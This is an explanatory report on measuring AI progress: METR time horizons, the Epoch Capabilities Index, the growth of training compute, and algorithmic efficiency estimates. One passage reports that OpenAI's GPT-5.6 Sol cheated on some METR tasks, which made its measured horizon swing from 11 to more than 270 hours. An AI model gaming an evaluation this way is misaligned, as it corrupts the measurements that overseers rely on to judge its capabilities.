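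METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the human time. METR then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

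chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β (different from the β in the scaling law) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

A horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

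The five-year growth factor for task length is 2 raised to the number of doublings in five years, so it depends only on the doubling time. METR at first found that task length doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found much faster growth when the trend was measured from a later starting date (METR, 2026).

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in five years |
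|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's original trend, 2019–2025 | about 450x |
| 196.5 days | Larger task set, models since 2019 | about 630x |
| 6 months | The thousandfold rate | 1,024x |
| 129 days | METR's later fit, models since 2023 | about 18,000x |
| 4 months | Round figure for recent growth | about 33,000x |
| 89 days | Larger task set, models since 2024 | about 1.5 million x |

The long-run trend falls short of a thousandfold gain in five years, and every recent one exceeds it. According to Metavert, the 129-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, so sampling error alone allows a five-year gain of anywhere from 3,000x to 190,000x. The 89-day trend is based on the shortest record. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, discusses recent models whose horizons doubled about every 3.5 months. It argues that growth will slow once reinforcement learning, in which models learn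 by attempting tasks and being scored, takes up a sizeable share of training compute. Developers can scale up a small part of their budget faster than the whole.

Five more years of growth at these rates would also make the time horizon harder to use as a measure. Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Multiplying that by 450 gives nearly three years of full-time work, and multiplying it by 33,000 gives about 200 years. METR counts something as one task only if people could not simply divide it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Few indivisible tasks would take one person 200 years, and nobody could time a person doing one.

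METR's tests reached a limit much sooner. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures, because only 5 of the 228 take people that long. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including plenty that the model fails. It estimated a horizon of about 17 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

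Small decisions by the analysts matter more as models fail fewer tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in how it fitted the curves, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. How analysts detect and treat cheating can matter far more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

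People who want to hand work to a model usually need it to succeed more than half the time. The horizons are four to ten times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
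| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

If models failed at random at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The real gap is larger, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary considerably in difficulty for a model. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of reliability level changes the estimate of how long a task models can do today more than the estimate of how fast that length is growing.

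Even a well-measured thousandfold gain in task length need not be a thousandfold gain in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in horizons may have come from models passing through this range.

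### Combined benchmark scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%.

To combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI borrows a statistical method from examiners, who use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is:

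score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models do not all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as the sets they take overlap. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a harder new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and a later model can skip the old one.

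The index has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the formula implies that on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the best model's score would rise from 50% this year to 80% next year, 94% the year after and 98.5% a year later. The benchmark is then *saturated*, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. The index can keep rising only if people keep writing harder tests.

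Points on the index can't be turned into a multiple, because the formula uses only the difference between C and D. Subtracting the same number from every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15% more capable. If it had set them at 30 and 50, the same test results would make GPT-5 look 67% more capable, and at 0.02 and 20.02, GPT-5 would look a thousand times as capable.

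Differences on the index are meaningful because a ten-point rise has the same effect on the odds of a correct answer to a given benchmark wherever on the scale it starts. The technologist and author Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of METR's 80% horizon, a measure of task length, has corresponded to about five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, and the 70 points gained in five years would be 14 doublings, or roughly 16,000x. However, this relationship comes from models that METR had already measured, and nobody knows whether it holds beyond them.

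The same increase in compute does not always raise the index by the same amount, either. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot check that explanation. If the finding is right, a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

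### Do the tests measure the right thing?

All three scales depend on tests that a computer can mark, and critics object that such tests either saturate or measure the wrong thing. Saturation is easier to fix, since researchers can add harder tasks, though these are slow and expensive to make. Developers can also game a test more easily when it has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's older task set had only six tasks that take two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training on such contests. METR has since increased its number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

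Harder tests of the same kind would not show whether a model can do ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, vague goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic marking. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline were also new to each task, so an experienced employee might do the same job much faster.

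Evidence from inside AI companies supports the objection. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the research tasks their models can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google's. Estimates based on the index and METR's horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

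A gap of that size matters to anyone deciding what to delegate today, but it matters less for a growth forecast. If tests always overstated task length by a factor of 41, a thousandfold gain on the test would still be a thousandfold gain at work, because the factor would cancel out of any ratio between two years. Performance on real work would lag test performance by a little over five doublings, or less than two years at four months per doubling. The gap weakens the thousandfold claim only if it is growing.

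Naam argues that it is, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Results at lower reliability look better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. Unless researchers had begun to hand over easier work, the length of task completed at those modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. Both results can be true if agents are succeeding more often at longer work but are still unreliable on short jobs. OpenAI's success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and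 a single horizon doesn't show this variation between kinds of work.

The usual reply to the critics is that many measures show the same trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Horizons lengthened at rates generally similar to METR's original seven-month doubling, though their lengths differed widely between fields.

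This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on METR's choice of software tasks. But the measures are not fully independent. They test models from the same few companies, and nearly all use tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers can train models directly on such tasks by reinforcement learning, because a computer can score every attempt. If skill at checkable tasks grew faster than skill at everything else, scores on all nine benchmarks would still rise together.

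Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues address that possibility in METR's most recent results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Their new evaluations include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Their judgement could still be improving rapidly from a low level, and repeated tests over several years would show whether it is. Until then, the thousandfold trend in task length applies to work that a computer can check.

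### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on the question. Prediction error is the right one for checking whether a bigger training run improved a model as much as expected, because it is the only one of the three with a formula that takes compute as an input. Prediction errors are comparable only between models that predict the same text and split it into tokens the same way.

A claim about how much work a model can do is best stated as a task length, along with the success rate and the kind of task. Task length is the only one of the three measures on which "a thousand times more capable" has a practical meaning. For example, someone could check a forecast of "a thousandfold longer software tasks at 80% reliability".

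The Epoch Capabilities Index is the measure to use for ranking models or seeing whether progress is speeding up, and its results should be reported in points, never as a multiple. Raw training compute is the figure to use for questions about chips, electricity or money, and none of the three is needed. Those limits apply to the number of operations a computer performs, whatever the resulting model can do.

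## How to break down past growth in training compute

Raw training compute grows because developers buy more chips, buy faster ones, run them for longer and keep them busier. These factors multiply, so modest yearly gains in each can produce a thousandfold gain in five years. A forecaster needs to know how much each one contributed, because some can keep growing while others are near their limits. It also helps to split the same growth into how much developers spent and how much computation each dollar bought.

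### Chips, speed, time and utilisation

For any training run:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running all of them for 100 days (8.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation would give about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

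Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 14x |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 8.4x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 5.6x |
| Utilisation | about 1.1x | 1.6x |
| All four multiplied | 4.0x | about 1,000x |

Leaving utilisation aside, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Because the factors multiply, Epoch AI calculates these shares from their logarithms. The product of the factors' growth rates is slightly below the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI finds by fitting total training compute directly. Developers don't publish every figure for every model, so each row covers a different set of models, and the utilisation row covers only 22.

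Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so from 40% it can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. Runs also can't keep getting eight times longer every five years. In a separate estimate for large language models, Epoch AI found that run length had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods could start later and get a better result. If run length keeps growing at that rate, the largest runs will reach nine months around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length and utilisation both stopped rising, more and faster chips would still increase training compute by 1.69 × 1.41, or 2.4x a year, which is 77-fold in five years.

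AI supercomputers have grown at about that pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up, between 2019 and early 2025. Computing speed grew 2.5x a year, with 1.6x coming from more chips and 1.6x from faster ones. Over five years, each factor contributed about tenfold, for a combined increase of roughly a hundredfold.

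The estimated growth rate depends on fitting a trend to many systems, and comparing only two can give a lower rate. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 chips. Six years later, Colossus had seven times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, so it was more than 50 times as powerful. That is growth of only 1.9x a year. The fitted trend is steeper because Summit, which was built for scientific research, was far ahead of most machines of its day.

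Three adjustments account for the difference between the growth in machine speed, 2.5x a year, and the growth in training compute, about 4x a year. Companies do nearly all the large training runs, and the speed of their machines grew 2.7x a year, faster than for governments and universities. Measuring each machine in the number format it handles fastest raises that rate to 3.0x. Training runs also became 1.4x longer each year, which brings the growth in compute to 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2x a year.

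Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company machine was consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training run of its time required. A developer willing to give a whole machine to one run could therefore use ten times as much compute without building anything, an increase equal to 20 months of growth at 4x a year. It could do so only once, and it would have to find other machines for its experiments.

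Growth at the largest sites may have sped up since then. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3x a year. But that is a short period, and the record at any time depends on a single site.

### Why chips got faster

Speed per chip has come from smaller transistors, specialised circuits, lower-precision numbers and larger packages. Designers can't repeat all of these indefinitely.

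Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units into the same area of silicon. The industry has shrunk transistors every few years for decades, and this will remain the most repeatable way to increase speed until transistors approach physical limits.

Matrix units are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once instead of one pair at a time. Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications, so the chip needs to fetch fewer instructions and less data for each one. Nvidia introduced these units in 2017 with the V100. The V100 did about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, six times as many as the P100 before it, with only 1.4 times as many transistors. Most of that jump came from a one-time design change. The jump may be why Epoch AI's trend shows speed per chip growing 1.6x a year when counted from 2017 but 1.4x when counted from 2018.

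Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the data a chip must move and shrinks its circuits, so the chip can usually do at least twice as many operations per second. Between 2019 and 2025, developers moved from training with 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly 8-bit numbers, and the newest chips also handle 4-bit numbers. Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, and rounding errors can spoil training well before a number is down to a single bit.

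A count of FLOP treats a 32-bit multiplication and an 8-bit one as equal, so some of the growth in training compute comes from switching to less precise operations. The figures for company machines give an idea of how much. Their performance grew 3.0x a year in the fastest format and 2.7x a year at a constant 16 bits, a difference of 1.1x a year. Over six years that compounds to about a doubling, which is what one halving of precision should give.

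Larger packages add less computing power than the speed per chip suggests. The machines that print chips can expose only about eight square centimetres of silicon at a time, and the H100 nearly fills that area. For the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia joined two such pieces and sold them as one chip. This doubles the speed per chip, but each piece is no faster and the buyer pays for twice as much silicon. In the table above, that gain would count under speed per chip, although it is more like buying a second chip.

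According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, and the rest of the 200-fold gain comes from spending more per chip.

### Money and price-performance

The split by money has only two factors:

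training FLOP = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Estimates of growth in the second factor, performance per dollar, range from about 1.3x to 1.5x a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the lowest figure. Epoch AI's study of run lengths uses 1.35x (interval 1.25x to 1.47x), and Epoch AI's newest estimate is 1.49x a year since 2023 (interval 1.36x to 1.66x).

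These estimates measure slightly different things. For an older one, Epoch AI used each chip's price at release, including its share of the server cost. The newest one leaves out the server and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter. It covers only twelve quarters, in which performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Because the trend includes that jump, it is an unreliable guide to growth over five years. The gain from the P100 to the GB300 also works out at about 1.49x a year over nine years, but it includes the one-off benefit of matrix units.

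The newest estimate is also conservative because it multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so a chip that is twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long counts as no faster. FLOP per dollar can grow faster when precision is ignored.

A middle value of 1.37x a year gives, over five years:

1.37⁵ ≈ 4.8

1,000 / 4.8 ≈ 207

Better price-performance provides less than a fivefold gain, so the remaining factor of about 200 has to come from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Using other values would change this remaining factor but not eliminate it.

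| Price-performance per year | Gain in five years | Left for money and longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30x | 3.7x | 270x |
| 1.37x | 4.8x | 207x |
| 1.49x | 7.3x | 136x |
| 1.66x | 12.6x | 79x |

How much of the factor of 207 comes from higher spending depends on what counts as the cost. A company that owns its chips can do more training by running them longer. If runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, they contribute a factor of 5.4 over five years, and the company's hardware spending has to grow by the remaining factor of 38, or 2.1x a year. That is close to the 1.9x annual growth that Pilz and colleagues found in the hardware cost of leading machines. Dividing their 2.5x annual growth in speed by 1.9x also gives a price-performance gain of 1.3x a year, in line with the direct estimates.

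For a company that rents chips by the hour, running them for twice as long costs as much as renting twice as many, so the whole factor of 207 is growth in spending. Charging each run for its share of the chips' working life gives the same result. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses this approach, estimating costs from the type and number of chips, the time they ran and their utilisation. Pilz and colleagues cite its estimate that total training costs, including researchers' pay, grew 2.4x a year up to 2023. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and training compute 5x, so compute per dollar must have grown about 1.4x a year, which again agrees with the estimates for chips.

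### The largest known runs

Growth looks smooth when a line runs through dozens of models, but the record for training compute has risen in jumps. The AlphaGo Zero figure below is converted from an estimate that OpenAI published in 2018. The figure for PaLM, a Google language model, comes from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the row above |
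|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 12x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.3x |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9x |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4x |

Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had grown 4x a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

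Training runs larger than Grok 4's may have gone unreported, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute. Outsiders have to estimate what was possible from the hardware. Ninety days of 8-bit training on the March 2025 version of Colossus, at 40% utilisation, would come to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the compute used for Grok 4. A run of that size was therefore possible by 2026, but this doesn't show that anyone did one.

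Developers sometimes correct a guess. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, so a leading model can evidently be far smaller than the largest one.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer using less training compute for a new model than for the previous one. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much compute for each numbered generation as for the one before, which would have put GPT-5 near 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier the same year.

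Developers train a model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text, and in *post-training*, developers shape it for use, including by reinforcement learning. Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training now achieved what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required time and experiments it couldn't spare while rivals were catching up.

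Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the compute budget would match the other 99% within eight months, and after that the whole run would have to grow. The reasoning is sound, but nobody outside the companies can check whether growth has returned, because no larger run is on record.

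Companies have less reason to do a very large training run if it doesn't produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. If so, Grok 4 shows what compute achieves with weaker methods, and the other companies may still gain from larger runs once they learn from experiments how to do them well.

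Training runs are also getting harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a small one, and it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute used for the large one. A smaller final run also doesn't necessarily mean less compute overall. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

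### A forecast from 2018

In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis of selected well-known AI systems. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months and grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. That rate is 11x a year, or about 145,000x in five years.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that the trend would soon become unaffordable. Compute for the largest run was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By his calculation, the cost of the largest run therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, experiments included, at about $10 million. For the most a company could spend on one project he took $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google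 at the time. The time left is then:

log₁₀($20 billion / $10 million) × 1.1 to 1.4 years = 3.3 × 1.1 to 1.4 years ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years

He assumed that a government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, about the share that the Manhattan Project took. At that level of spending, the trend could last five or six years. A new kind of hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years, so he concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years.

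In his footnotes, Carey mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, as the number of factors of ten it grew per year. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and each limit arrives a few months sooner, but his conclusion doesn't change.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI took the opposite view, telling a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. Ben Garfinkel, Carey's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed with Carey. He added that if recent progress had needed a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each additional unit of compute was contributing less than people had thought, and progress would slow when growth in compute did. One reply was that the same evidence might mean AI systems were more capable than people had realised, since nobody could measure capability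 precisely enough to rule that out.

The trend had ended before Carey wrote about it. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.5 months would have multiplied compute by more than 400 in that time, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. By March 2023 the trend would have reached 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 1/3,000 of that, so Brockman's forecast was badly wrong.

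Carey was right that the pace couldn't last, but money didn't stop it. Even Grok 4, seven years later, cost a fortieth of his limit for a company. He had called his figures upper bounds and allowed that the trend might stop sooner for other reasons. One reason was that the trend had never been as fast as it looked. AlphaGo Zero was the highest point in OpenAI's data, and Epoch AI found that including the AlphaGo programs makes growth seem faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that developers at first scaled up cheaply on small clusters of chips but needed large dedicated clusters beyond about 10²² FLOP, so the number of chips, one of the four factors, was no longer easy to increase.

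Carey's assumption about prices has held up better. He assumed that the price of compute falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which means price-performance improves 1.2x to 1.8x a year. Later estimates of 1.3x to 1.5x fall within that range, so his method can be reused with newer figures if we treat its answer as a latest possible date. If compute grows 4x a year and price-performance 1.37x, the cost of the largest run rises 2.9x a year. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025, that cost would pass $20 billion around the end of 2028 and reach about $100 billion in mid-2030, when compute would have grown a thousandfold. It would pass Carey's limit for a government, $200 billion, early in 2031.

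## How to measure the gains from better algorithms

At current growth rates, a thousandfold increase in raw training compute would bring the cost of the largest run to about $100 billion by mid-2030. Better algorithms lower that cost because they achieve the same result with fewer FLOP. If they cut the FLOP needed fourfold every year, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in five years even if raw compute stayed constant.

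Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from under twofold to about sixtyfold a year. All are based on choosing a level of performance, finding the least training compute that reached it in an earlier year and in a later one, and dividing the first amount by the second. If reaching some level took 10²¹ FLOP in 2020 and 10¹⁹ in 2024, algorithms improved 100-fold in four years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

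### AlexNet for a forty-fourth of the computation

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured the gains from better algorithms in image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. When AlexNet makes five guesses at what a picture shows, one of them is right 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch and recorded how much computation each needed to match that accuracy.

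By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold. The best network, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as many FLOP per pass. A 44-fold fall in seven years is about 1.7x a year, or roughly 14x in five years. Moore's law would have given only 11x over the same period.

The figure depends on details that have little to do with progress. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. The choice of target can matter too. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an early network can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard enough target, the early network might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Hernandez and Brown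 found almost the same rate with a harder target, which is reassuring, but they tried only one.

Progress on other tasks was faster. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown also thought that 44x might greatly understate progress in image recognition, because the measurement starts with AlexNet and leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

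A forum post from the period, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, extended the image-recognition trend to 2030 and got a gain of about 160x over the decade, which its author widened to between 100x and 1,000x. A commenter objected that once a problem has been solved, it is easy to find ways to solve it again with less compute, and that those gains may not help with unsolved problems. This objection still applies to the newest estimates. The author later added a note saying he felt less confident about algorithmic progress.

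### Three estimates for language models

Retraining old language models at large scale would cost too much, so researchers infer the rate from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard texts. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data:

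L = A/(N × e^(gY))^α + B/(D × e^(hY))^β

Y is the number of years since the starting date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and amount of data. The formula has no floor on prediction error because the data were too noisy to locate one. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given prediction error halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. The original interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. A recalculation with updated data gives a range of 1.5x to 64x a year for the efficiency gain.

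Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of 22,000x. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000x, because nobody trained a 2014 model with enough compute to test it. Models also got bigger as methods got better, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has worked on the same problem, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

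Ho led a second study with a different approach. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of its methods. Models that share a recipe but differ in size have the same b, so they reveal k. Meta's Llama family offered three such sets, with an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute required is then:

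e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimate. The original Llama models give 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives about 20x. Including the uncertainty in each estimate, the range is from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. These estimates come from only twelve models, four in each set.

The same study found a gain of 9x a year when it tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models. The two groups differ because a company can build a leading model with mediocre methods if it spends enough on compute.

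The fastest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses the average scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16x reduction in compute a year, and a weighted average was 57x. Individual slopes ranged from 2x, for two models released five weeks apart, to 30,000x. Scher guessed 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

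| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | – | 14x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x | 180x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x | 7,800x |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2x to 200x | 1 million x |
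| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57x | 2x to 200x | 600 million x |

The highest rate, 57x a year, can't last for long. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023. After five years at that rate, a developer could match it with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a fifteenth of what AlexNet used in 2012.

### Catching up is easier than leading

MIRI's estimate is so high partly because it measures *catch-up*, how quickly others can reach an existing level of capability with less compute. This differs from the growth of effective compute at the frontier, which is harder to measure because nobody has run an earlier year's methods with today's compute.

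A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But the teacher has to be trained first, and the student's compute total normally leaves out the compute used to do that. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't necessarily improve on the best models.

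One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their capabilities, made their successors look unusually efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without those two, the average fell from 57x to 44x, while the median stayed at 16x. Two other objections from commenters are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra computation on every answer, which training compute does not include.

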